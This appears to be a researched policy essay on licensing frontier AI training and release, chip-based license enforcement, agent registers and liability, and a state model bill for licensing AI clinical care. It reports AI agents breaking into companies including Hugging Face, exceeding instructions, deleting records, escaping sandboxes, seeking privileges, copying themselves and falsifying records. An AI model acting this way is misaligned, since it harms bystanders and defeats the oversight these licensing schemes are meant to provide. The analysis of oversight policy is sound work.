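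Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, suggested getting the expertise from private regulators, whose services governments would require AI companies to buy. These firms could pay engineers more than a government agency does. But a company would prefer a lenient regulator, and a regulator that depended on its fees would want to keep it as a customer. The government would therefore need to know enough to tell a good private regulator from a bad one. That is probably easier than judging each model because a regulator leaves a record of its decisions, although that record would contain little evidence about kinds of disaster that have never happened.

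The FDA knew much less when it began than it does now, and it learned more partly because companies had to submit evidence to it. An AI agency could start the same way, with registration and accident reports, and begin to refuse licenses once it had tests it could defend. But a serious accident may come first, as one did with drugs in 1937.

### Altman's later positions

Altman's support for regulation had limits from the start. Eight days after he asked the Senate to require licenses, he said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later, he said it had no plans to leave.

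On May 8, 2025, Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to copy Europe and create a heavy-handed system of prior government approval for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous" and asked for sensible regulation that would not slow American companies down. The question was leading, and a person can support a light license while opposing a heavy one. But in 2023 Altman had proposed licensing the release of powerful models, which is a system of prior approval. By 2025 he was warning about the drawbacks of prior approval and no longer asking for the agency.

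Altman moved partway back toward his earlier position in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported the company's new position on September 9. A few days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow frontier development and let outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to the news agency ANI. Without a law requiring it to admit them, OpenAI could withdraw that promise and legally keep training models. If a license required it, a company that refused could lose its permission to train.

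## Detailed designs for licensing frontier training and release, 2024 and 2025

The proposals of 2023 did not specify what a frontier developer would have to put in a license application or how an official would judge it. Researchers and campaigners proposed answers over the next two years. In September 2025, two senators introduced a bill that would require government testing of the largest models.

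*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes rules that could tighten in stages into a licensing system. A company would first notify the government of a large training run, then submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually need approval to start. To release a model, the company would at first share its own test results, then let outside bodies run tests, and eventually need a regulator's permission. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, thought regulators could focus on five to ten companies, because frontier training needs huge data centers and scarce chips.

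### ControlAI's three licenses

The campaign group ControlAI wants to prevent the development of AI that surpasses human intelligence. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which has an American and an international version, proposes three licenses. In the American version, Congress would turn the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, into an independent commission with members from both parties. Fees from regulated companies could fund the commission.

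| License | Who needs it | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train | Submit a detailed plan for managing risks, including how to shut down a system that proves too dangerous |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centers that can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second | Track their hardware and check who their customers are |
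| Application | Developers who build a product on a licensed model | Declare the product's purpose and sector, and keep any changes to the model within the safety rules |

The compute license would make secret training runs harder. A data center right at the license's threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second would need more than three years to train a model that requires a training license. Finishing in three months would take about 13 times as much computing power. The regulator would therefore know about a facility long before it was large enough for a frontier run. But about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach the threshold, so many universities and small companies would need a compute license too.

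The application license would cover companies that turn a licensed model into an agent. Under ControlAI's proposal, an application would be approved automatically if it was similar to one already licensed and added no significant capabilities. This could miss a dangerous change. For example, giving a model access to a shop's database may not improve its test scores, but it greatly increases the damage the model can do.

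ControlAI would also prohibit four things outright, even below the thresholds: AI that surpasses humans at general tasks, systems whose developers cannot make a convincing safety case, systems that break out of their designated environment, and AI that improves or develops other AI. If a developer broke these rules, the regulator in ControlAI's international version could revoke its licenses, delete its systems and prosecute it. A board of experts could also order a shutdown.

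The last prohibition is so broad that, read literally, it would stop a developer from using an AI coding assistant to write training software. A regulator that read it this way could revoke almost any developer's license at its discretion. Neither version provides insurance or compensation for people injured by a licensed system.

### Five stages of approval

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) follows an application from the first plans for a model until after its release. Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration that borrows its procedures mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs. The process has five stages, and the developer needs the regulator's approval to move from one to the next.

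In the first stage, the developer discusses its plans with the regulator and reports how much computation it expects to use. The process covers models above 10^26 FLOP, and the regulator can also include a smaller model if it has an unusual design.

The developer then applies for permission to train. It must describe the model and its data, give a timetable, and show that its safety measures and data centers are adequate. It must also predict how well the model will perform at several points during training. A board of officials and independent experts checks these predictions because they determine how much protection the training run needs.

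During training, the developer compares the model's performance with its predictions. If a model already matches the best existing systems a third of the way through, the board can stop the run. Developers would have a reason to predict carefully, since overestimating means paying for unnecessary security and underestimating risks a pause.

During the months of training, the regulator and developer agree on what the finished model must do and which experiments will show that it does. Aircraft rules show how precise such requirements can be. A two-engine plane that has climbed to 400 feet after takeoff must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2%, and its emergency lights must work for 10 minutes after a crash landing. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32.

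In the fourth stage, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator repeats a sample of them. The regulator has full access to the model and should keep its choice of sample secret, so the developer cannot prepare for it. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can provide more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask to release it in a narrower setting. A successful developer receives a "model deployment card" that lists the permitted uses, and any other use is illegal.

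After release, the developer must keep testing the model with the latest techniques and report accidents and near misses. The regulator inspects the developer and can fine it or suspend or revoke the certificate.

Salvador would apply these rules to a developer's internal use of a model as well as to its sale. This would close the kind of gap that let doctors give patients thalidomide as an experiment, provided the regulator can find out what happens inside the company. Salvador suggests stronger whistleblower protection as one way to get that information.

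The list of requirements is the weakest part of the design. Aviation regulators know why a plane must meet a minimum climb rate, but nobody has an equivalent threshold for how rarely a model must deceive its operator. Salvador does not attempt a full list and suggests that early requirements could rely more on broad principles. The regulator would then face the same problem as any official judging a safety case for a new kind of system.

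To show that approval works, Salvador notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes crashes abroad, including those of FAA-certified Boeing 737 MAX planes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about the plane's flight-control software. An AI regulator would depend even more on what developers told it, because it would have much less experience.

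### The comparison with nuclear plants

A company traditionally needs one license to build a nuclear plant in the United States and another to operate it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) cite this arrangement as a model for AI. Permission to train would correspond to the construction permit, and permission to release to the operating license.

The second decision matters more for AI. Engineers know roughly how a reactor will behave before they build it, but a developer may discover what a model can do only after training it. Since 1989, nuclear companies have been able to apply for a combined license that settles most questions before construction. An AI regulator could hardly do the same, since it would have to approve a model's release before the model existed.

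The first decision also has to cover more than it would for a reactor, which cannot melt down before it is fueled. A thief could copy a partly trained model, or an agent could cause damage during a test. Mark and Scher therefore suggest safeguards such as keeping the model off outside networks and preventing anyone from copying it out.

By the time a developer applies to release a model, it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and officials will find it politically hard to refuse. The training license lets them object before the developer has spent most of that money. Salvador would accept requiring approval only for release at first and adding approval for training once models became more attractive to thieves.

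### Who crosses a fixed threshold

Some governments have used compute thresholds, though not to license developers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report models above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Belfield explains that governments use compute as a stand-in for danger because they can measure it before training, but often learn what a model can do only afterward.

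More developers cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Salvador puts its cost at about $100 million. At that price, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $500 million in 2022, when OpenAI trained the model. Salvador reports that training computation was growing more than fourfold a year while spending doubled every nine months (about 2.5-fold a year). These rates imply that a dollar bought about 1.6 times as much computation each year as the year before.

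The table assumes that this trend continues and that developers' budgets stay the same. The numbers of developers are invented.

| Year | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Developers who can afford it | Cost of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $500 million | 3 | $50 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | 8 | $20 million |
| 2026 | $80 million | 25 | $8 million |
| 2028 | $30 million | 70 | $3 million |

A regulator that expected three applicants in 2022 would have 25 by 2026, even if no developer had increased its budget. At ControlAI's lower threshold, a developer would need a license for a training run costing $8 million. The actual cost in 2026 may differ because Salvador's figures end in 2024, but cheaper computing would bring more developers over the threshold whatever the rate of improvement.

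Raising the threshold 1.6-fold each year, to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP by 2028, would keep the cost of reaching it at $500 million. But dangerous capabilities take less computation as training methods improve, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A single threshold therefore cannot both limit the regulator's workload and cover every dangerous model.

Salvador's proposed power to require licenses for smaller models with unusual designs would help, as would ControlAI's suggestion to use tests of general intelligence alongside computation. But both would make it harder for a developer to know in advance whether it needs a license.

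### A license inside the chip

A regulator also needs a way to stop a developer that trains without permission. Belfield would let governments deny such a company the chips it needs for a frontier run, and would bar countries that fail to regulate frontier training from importing the most advanced chips. The import ban would put some pressure on foreign developers, whom an American agency cannot license, but much less on those in a country that makes its own advanced chips. Neither measure would stop companies from using chips they already had.

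*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes a control on AI chips that would keep working after they are sold. Each chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could block a very large computation unless the owner had an unexpired license. The processors would communicate with one another, so a developer couldn't avoid the limit by dividing a training run among thousands of chips.

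Suppose a regulator issues three-month licenses. It checks a developer's safety plan and sends a digitally signed permission to the developer's chips, which verify the signature and start training. In the second month, the regulator discovers that the developer has concealed an accident. It refuses to sign the next permission, which doesn't require winning a lawsuit or sending police to a data center. When the current permission expires, the chips stop the run, but they can still do smaller jobs.

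The regulator could act faster by issuing week-long licenses, but a technical fault or a backlog at its office might then stop lawful training. Owners might try to avoid new rules by keeping their chips offline. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could require regular software updates, perhaps every three months, and block a chip that missed one. If someone opened the case, the chip would erase its secret keys and might permanently disable itself.

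In April 2025, this system was still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but they expected early versions to be less secure and to handle only simpler rules. The case would have to withstand attacks by foreign governments. The encryption then available on AI chips did not work for jobs spread across several chips, as every frontier training run is. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would fix this. Petrie and colleagues also expected American export controls to create demand for the technology, citing rules from January 2025 that the Commerce Department said in May it would rescind.

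Even a finished design would take years to have an effect, because developers would have to replace the chips they already own. It would not help against a model whose weights were already on ordinary computers. Belfield describes a simpler check that could be used in the meantime. An auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips to learn whether they are in use, though not what they are computing. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

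Whoever signs the licenses would have great power over everyone who depends on the chips. Petrie and colleagues consider several possible signers, from the chip's owner to a group of governments acting together. They also discuss guaranteeing that some kinds of work would always be permitted. A hospital could then keep using an approved model even if the model's developer lost permission to train the next one.

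### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On September 29, 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Releasing a model without complying would be illegal, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

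The testers would estimate how likely a model was to cause an "adverse AI incident," such as a threat to critical infrastructure or a loss of control. The bill defines loss of control broadly enough to include a system operating beyond the scope its operator intended, such as an agent that deleted a shop's records without instructions.

The bill resembles a licensing law because a developer may release a model only if it meets a legal condition. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) describes it as "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become active regulation. But no official would decide whether a model was safe enough to release. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found. A developer that had cooperated fully could release its model even if the department reported that it might help someone attack the power grid. The bill also does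 not state that testing must finish before release.

The department could not suspend or revoke anything on safety grounds. A developer that withheld its training data would lose the right to release its model, but could regain that right by handing over the data.

The ban on release also does not cover internal use. Under the bill, a company "deploys" a model when it gives someone outside the company access to it. A developer could connect a powerful agent to the internet from its own computers without deploying it. The duty to take part in testing starts earlier, when a company begins a training run, so officials could ask about the agent but could not order the company to turn it off.

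Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judges the fine high enough to hurt even the largest companies. For a model that earns $10 million a day, however, the minimum fine would work like a 10% tax, though the fine could be larger because the bill sets no maximum. It would be easy to detect a company that released a model publicly without taking part, but harder to detect one that took part and concealed some of its data.

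People a model might harm would benefit only if developers acted on the reports. Some of the testing would be classified, and the bill gives people who are harmed no right to sue. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework had included that right and a public database of serious incidents. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, wanted any testing before release to be paired with reporting of harms afterward.

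A true license might come later, because the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days, including licensing requirements based on the test results. It would also have to prepare options for controlling artificial superintelligence, possibly including nationalization, if that seemed likely to arise. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

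Testing first and licensing later is a sensible response to the objection that regulators lack a reliable test for a dangerous model. But the bill provides no new money for the work, and the department could change the compute threshold only after a resolution approving the change passed Congress and became law. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed the bill's referral to a Senate committee, on the day it was introduced, as the latest action. Members of Congress introduced other bills after the agent break-ins that year.

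### Free speech and prior restraint

A company that needs government permission to release a model could argue that the requirement is a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints.

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get an export license before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court agreed that his code was speech. In 1999, an appeals panel ruled the licensing scheme unconstitutional because it gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked procedural protections. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision is not binding.

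Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss. They doubt that it protects model weights, which are instructions to a machine and communicate nothing to people. It probably protects text that a person uses a model to produce. A court might therefore treat a license to release a model as a restriction on speech.

Mark and Scher reply that the Constitution allows the government to license speech if the scheme has four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. An AI licensing law could easily include a deadline and a right of appeal.

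The other two safeguards conflict with the designs. Salvador would make the developer prove that its model is safe, but the fourth safeguard requires the government to justify a refusal. The Supreme Court has not settled how far that burden extends. In a 1990 case about Dallas's licenses for sexually oriented businesses, three justices thought the city did not have to bear it and three thought it did. Salvador would also rely on broad principles at first, which would give officials the kind of discretion that troubled the judges in Bernstein's case.

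The safeguards may be unnecessary if a licensing rule is content-neutral, meaning it does not single out particular subjects or opinions. The government then has to show only that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. Mark and Scher think tests for deception or power-seeking could qualify because they target what a model does. Courts have upheld other rules on software, including one that required sellers of a trading program to register with a federal agency.

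A test of whether a model will output instructions for making a biological weapon is harder to defend, because it depends on the content of the output. The government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from training terrorist organizations, even in resolving conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent.

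Critics can answer that a language model does almost everything by producing text, so a rule about its conduct is also a rule about its speech. Safety training can also change a model's political slant as a side effect. Mark and Scher accept that the line between conduct and speech is blurred, but they distinguish safety tests from true censorship, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to criticize the Communist Party. The distinction depends on what the regulator tests for. An official with vague powers could use a safety license to demand changes to a model's politics, which is a good reason for clear standards.

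A license to train should be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a license to release, since a company that trains a model in private has not published anything. An outright ban would be harder to defend. If the First Amendment protects AI, ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence might have to meet the test from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, which requires proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks, even existential ones, would meet that test.

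The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output is speech. Mark and Scher work for organizations concerned with AI risk, and a developer's lawyers would read the same cases less favorably to licensing. Mark and Scher expect administrative law to be a bigger obstacle than the First Amendment. Courts do not let an agency claim a power of great economic and political importance unless Congress has clearly granted it, so an existing agency probably could not create a frontier license without a new statute.

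## Licenses and registration for AI agents and their operators, 2025 and 2026

From 2025, several proposals sought to license AI agents or their operators, or to list agents on a register, because a license to train or release a model does not cover the operator who later gives the agent a password and a bank card. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that agents may need a counterpart to occupational licensing. Before an agent could work in law, finance or the management of critical infrastructure, its builders would have to train it in specified ways for that work. Governments might also require agents to deal only on approved platforms that allow monitoring.

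Hadfield and Clark had earlier proposed private regulators. Hadfield and Koh, an economist at MIT, raise agent licensing as a question for economists. They do not design a system, and they leave open whether a public or private body would issue the licenses and whether some agents would be too dangerous to license.

An examiner can test an exact copy of an agent on thousands of simulated cases before it does any real work, which is impossible with a person. But the operator can change the agent's instructions, tools or underlying model the next day, and a small change can have wide effects. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code then gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. A license would therefore have to name the exact model, instructions and tools that the examiner tested,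 and lapse when any of them changed, so an operator that updated its agent every month would need a new examination each month.

Hadfield and Koh propose licensing mainly to make markets work, which mostly concerns an agent's customers. A legal agent that knows the law well could still serve its client by fabricating evidence against the other side. To protect the other side, the examiner would also have to test how the agent treats people it does not work for.

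### What a register would record

Most rules for agents depend on knowing who an agent belongs to. Companies must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and people have birth certificates and social security numbers. Hadfield and Koh, like Chan and colleagues in 2025, point out that agents have no equivalent.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that existing technical protocols let an agent connect to a database, communicate with other agents and prove that it has a valid login, but do not establish who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who gave it authority had the right to do so. They propose an Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which a register would tie each agent to one or more identified people or companies. The agent's entry would come with machine-readable legal terms, and software would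 check the agent's actions against those terms and current law in real time.

To be useful to an outsider, a registry entry would need at least the operator's legal name, the model and version, the powers the operator has granted the agent, the insurer, an emergency contact, and whether the registration is still valid. It would also need a public key, a number that anyone can use to check a digital signature made with the agent's matching secret key.

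Suppose an agent tries to order books from a shop's website. The agent sends its registration number, and the website looks it up in the register. The website then sends a random number, which the agent signs with its secret key. If the signature matches the public key in the register, the website checks whether the registration is valid and whether the agent is allowed to spend the amount of the order. This could all take less than a second, and web browsers already check the identity of websites in a similar way.

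A matching signature shows only that the sender has the right key. An operator could replace the registered model with a cheaper one and keep using the key, or someone else could steal the key. Inspectors could check for such substitutions, and so could secure hardware like the guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose for AI chips.

### Who answers for a registered agent

The simplest rule would make the registered person liable for everything the agent does. Hadfield and Koh see two legal obstacles. Courts seldom hold people responsible for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented, and they usually hold an employer liable only for acts within the authority it gave the employee. If a user tells an agent to "go make $1 million," it is hard to know which acts the user authorized.

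Blycha and colleagues think foreseeability is less of an obstacle. A defendant has to foresee only the general kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. Published incidents have shown that agents can exceed their instructions and do irreversible damage, so a company that deploys one should expect that risk. This argument is strong against a company that gives an agent access to its servers, but weaker against someone who buys a shopping agent and uses it as advertised, because that person may have no way to limit what the agent does.

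Hadfield and Koh also consider treating the agent as a legal person, like a corporation. The agent could then be sued and would need its own assets for a court to seize. Without further rules, an owner could deliberately make the agent judgment-proof by putting $1,000 in its account and sending it to do work that might cause $100,000 of harm. The law would therefore also have to require insurance or a minimum level of assets.

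A register mainly protects people who choose to deal with an agent, because they can check its entry first. A shopkeeper whose records an agent deletes has no chance to check, so a register would help only afterward, and only if the agent left its registration number in the shop's logs.

### Striking off an agent that can be copied

An AI agent may have thousands of copies that share one registration. Revoking that registration makes every website that checks the register refuse all of them at once, whereas striking off a doctor stops only one person from practicing. This is useful when the copies share a dangerous fault, but it also interrupts copies doing harmless work, such as booking hospital appointments.

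An effective penalty for agents has to fall on the people who run them, because an operator could register the same agent again under a new number unless the register also barred the operator. The register would have to record who owns each operator too, since a barred company could otherwise set up another company and apply in its name.

Websites that check the register for every transaction would refuse an agent as soon as it was struck off. Those that download a list of struck-off agents once a day could keep accepting its orders for up to a day, or 1,440 orders if it placed one a minute. But checking every transaction would let the register's owner see what everyone's agents were doing, and a fault in the register could stop them all.

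Striking an agent off the register also has no effect where nobody checks the register. Blycha and colleagues argue that organizations should admit only registered agents, which would make an unregistered copy much less useful for ordinary business. But an agent that logs in with an employee's stolen password looks like the employee, and the agents that broke into companies in 2026 got in without requesting access. Blycha and colleagues also cite research that Anthropic published in October 2026, which found that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data center. A register could help organizations refuse such copies, but it could not shut them down.

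Another open question is how long a register should keep records of an agent's misconduct. Lasting records deter bad behavior, because future customers can refuse to deal with an agent that broke its promises. But Hadfield and Koh note that such records may also lead customers to give all their business to a few agents with long, favorable histories, and that an agent might learn to erase or falsify its record. If customers were the only ones who could add complaints, the record would leave out most harm to bystanders.

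### Duties that grow with an agent's powers

Many agents only do low-risk tasks such as summarizing documents, and registering or examining all of them would be wasteful. Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organizations adopt AI, argued on the news site Common Dreams that the requirements for an agent should depend on what it can do. He would consider whether it has login credentials or can run code, reach outside networks or spend money. Under his proposal, an agent with such powers would need safeguards such as an isolated environment, limited credentials, detailed logs, limits on how fast it can act, a reliable way to shut it down, and human approval for major actions.

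Tsipursky argues that regulators can observe these powers more easily than intelligence. An agent either can or cannot reach a protected database, whereas experts can argue for years over whether a model has reached human-level intelligence. The rule would also cover small models below every compute threshold. He also wants companies to report serious incidents to a regulator by a deadline, with enough evidence for outsiders to reconstruct what happened.

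An agent's powers may exceed those its operator gave it. An agent allowed only to run code in an isolated environment might find a flaw in that environment and reach the internet. Tsipursky therefore wants evaluators to test whether agents seek greater privileges or use their tools in unintended ways. Harmless permissions can also become dangerous in combination. An agent that can read a company's invoices and send email, but cannot make payments, could still persuade a customer to pay money into a criminal's account.

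Tsipursky's list could define classes of license, though he does not propose licensing. Drivers similarly need a different license for a heavy truck than for a car. These duties would protect bystanders better than most schemes for frontier developers, because network access and credentials let an agent reach strangers' computers.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) instead propose restricting who may use powerful systems. Anyone could use a limited system for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses could use more capable systems, but might have to register and prove their identity to use the stronger ones. Only vetted organizations could use frontier systems, and the provider would log their use and could cut them off.

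A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its declared purpose and safety record. If these factors indicate different tiers, the strictest applies. Toh and Jain measure autonomy on a scale from zero, for a system that only answers prompts, to four, for one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change how it runs. Level three covers systems that act in the outside world for long periods under delegated authority. Autonomy at level three or four counts toward placing a system in the strictest tier, even if its test scores do not.

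A coding agent that works unattended for hours on a company's servers would be level three, so many small businesses might need vetting to use tools they already rely on. Toh and Jain want an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to certify each system's tier. They would ban publishing the weights of top-tier systems. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using less than $200 of computing.

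The main benefit of these tiers for bystanders is that investigators could trace a frontier system's actions to an identified organization. Vetting may keep criminals out, but it would do little to prevent accidents at respectable companies. OpenAI would surely have passed any vetting for access to its own model, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face. The proposal also includes no insurance or fund for people a vetted user injures.

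The bill in Congress most directly about agents is the Stop Rogue AI Act. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, announced it on September 9, 2026. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, under the bill Congress would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop ways to discover and control agents. NIST's guidelines would cover how organizations can track agents, verify who built them, monitor what they do and decide whether their uses are acceptable.

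NIST writes technical standards and does not license or fine companies, so the bill, as WLRN describes it, would produce guidance rather than a permit that an operator could lose. The guidance could still help bystanders. If the bookshop could reliably tell agents from people, it could refuse agents it did not recognize. A later licensing law would also need a standard way to identify agents, which this bill could provide.

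### A state license to provide care through AI

Medicine has the most detailed proposal for licensing an operator. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. The bill would let a state license a company to diagnose patients, order tests and prescribe drugs through AI, except controlled substances such as opioids.

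The company needs a license for some services, depending on how independently the AI acts and how sick the patient is. A tool that only provides information is always exempt.

| Patient's condition | AI suggests what to do | AI acts under a clinician's supervision | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | No license | License only if it orders drugs, tests or devices | License |
| Chronic or non-critical | No license | License | License |
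| Critical or time-sensitive | License if people rely on it in place of a clinician's judgment | License | License |

Developing a model or running it privately requires no license. The duties begin when a company offers care to patients, so a medical company could build a licensed service on a general-purpose model without the model's developer needing a license.

The director of the state's professional licensing division has 30 days to say whether an application is complete and then 90 days to decide, with 30 more if the company's data collection needs a full research ethics review. If the director misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional license once one of its officials swears, under penalty of perjury, that it meets the minimum requirements for insurance, bonding, safety and reporting. The license lasts 90 days or until the director decides, whichever comes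 first. If the office is overloaded, a company that nobody has examined could therefore treat patients for up to three months.

An ordinary provisional license lasts at least two years, unless the company proves sooner that it is ready for a full one. To get the full license, it must perform at least as well as a reasonably careful human clinician in the same specialty. Until then, the director can limit where it works, how many patients it takes and which conditions it treats, and can require doctors to review its decisions.

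The limits on place and patient numbers do not apply to consenting patients with a high need for care, if a doctor refers them or confirms the need. High-need patients include people with several chronic conditions and anyone who cannot see a suitable clinician soon enough. A limit of 500 patients might therefore restrict very little in a rural state with few doctors.

### What could cost the company its license

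The director can suspend or revoke a license if the company falls below the standard of care or breaks the act or the division's rules. The director can also suspend the license of a company that has done nothing wrong, if its annual data show that the AI's results have become less safe. Smaller penalties include reprimands, fines, probation and restrictions on the license, so the director would not face the choice that California's DMV had with Cruise before 2026. The company can appeal to a court.

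Investigators would depend on records of how the AI reached its decisions. The company must keep for two years a copy of every version it uses, so that auditors can replay a patient's case. But this duty does not cover parts the company cannot access, such as a general-purpose language model it rents from a developer. If that model made the mistake, auditors might be unable to reproduce it.

The director would also find it hard to tighten the rules. Any general rule that materially restricts what licensed companies may do needs the votes of two-thirds of a nine-member advisory board, so any four members can block it. Such a rule also needs written findings that the risk to patients is real and that no milder rule would address it. The governor appoints all the board's members and can remove them at any time. Four are health care professionals, four are experts in fields such as AI and health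 administration, and one represents the public.

The institute defends this rule as protection against doctors who want to keep out competitors. The studies of dentists and nurse practitioners suggest the concern is reasonable. But *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), on the physician-written blog Nonalgorithmic, argues in reply that the two-thirds rule and other provisions plainly serve the economic interests of AI companies.

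### Insurance for patients, and what bystanders get

Applicants need malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, adjusted for the number of patients they treat. The act gives the example of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. The company must also provide a surety bond of at least $50,000 for claims and failures the insurance does not cover. If it closes or loses its license, its insurance must continue to cover old claims until a year after the state's deadline for malpractice suits, which helps keep a revocation from leaving victims with nobody to pay them.

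The example amounts suit a doctor better than an AI system. Suppose both make one serious mistake in every 100,000 consultations. A doctor with 5,000 consultations a year would make one such mistake in 20 years. An AI service with a million consultations a year would make ten each year, and if each led to a $1 million claim, a policy with a $3 million annual limit would leave $7 million unpaid. The director could require more cover because the act takes the number of patients into account, but a state that copied the example amounts would leave most of these patients without full compensation.

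During the provisional period, the act limits damages for pain and suffering to an amount each state would choose. The limit does not apply to gross negligence, and patients can still recover all their medical costs and lost wages. A patient whose AI provider acts without supervision must be told that the limit may apply, and can refuse those terms. Every company whose AI acts with or without supervision must appoint a doctor as medical director, but the director is not liable for the AI's mistakes merely because of that role.

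The model act has no rule requiring an AI provider to protect people other than its patients. Human clinicians sometimes have such a duty. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient threatens. Suppose an AI provider wrongly tells a patient with epilepsy that it is safe to drive, and the patient has a seizure and hits a cyclist. The act makes the provider liable to the patient and requires it to act "solely in the best clinical interest of the patient," but courts would have to decide whether it owed the cyclist anything. The provider might at least have to report the crash, since the act's definition of an adverse event includes serious physical harm without limiting it to patients.

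### The bills in Idaho and Iowa, and the doctors' reply

Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions of the act in 2026, but neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic. The Iowa bill also made a company or other legal entity the license holder. The Cicero Institute published version 2.0 in August and version 2.1 in September. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted the act as a draft. Drafts become official policy only after ALEC's board approves them, according to its *Clinical AI Services Act*. Nonalgorithmic expects more legislatures to consider licensing medical AI in 2027.

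The American Medical Association (AMA) accepts that AI will take over some clinical tasks but opposes treating it as a doctor. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the AMA insisted that doctors remain central to patient care. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes an AMA policy that AI tools must work within a physician-led team. A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (2026) in March went further, calling for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers."

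The AMA's nonbinding framework of October 13 also uses the word "licensure" for AI, but in a different sense. A footnote defines it as permission for an AI system to do a defined clinical job, and distinguishes it from a license to practice medicine. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the AMA wants clinicians to identify what an AI system does, examine the evidence that it works well, decide how much supervision it needs, and determine who is responsible for the outcome.

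The AMA and the Cicero Institute differ mainly over what a license covers. The AMA would license one function at a time, such as reading a certain kind of scan, and a company would need new evidence before adding another. The institute would license the company as a provider, though it would also restrict the company to the AI's tested purpose and the limits of its license.

They also disagree about liability. In a brief on October 29, the AMA argued that developers should be responsible for what they build, health systems for how they use it, and doctors for judgments they can meaningfully make. On November 9 it adopted a policy that vendors, manufacturers or distributors should pay when a defective AI product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy would give patients a claim against a company that may be much richer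 than the license holder. It would also spare the AMA's members from lawsuits, just as a requirement for physician-led teams would preserve their work.

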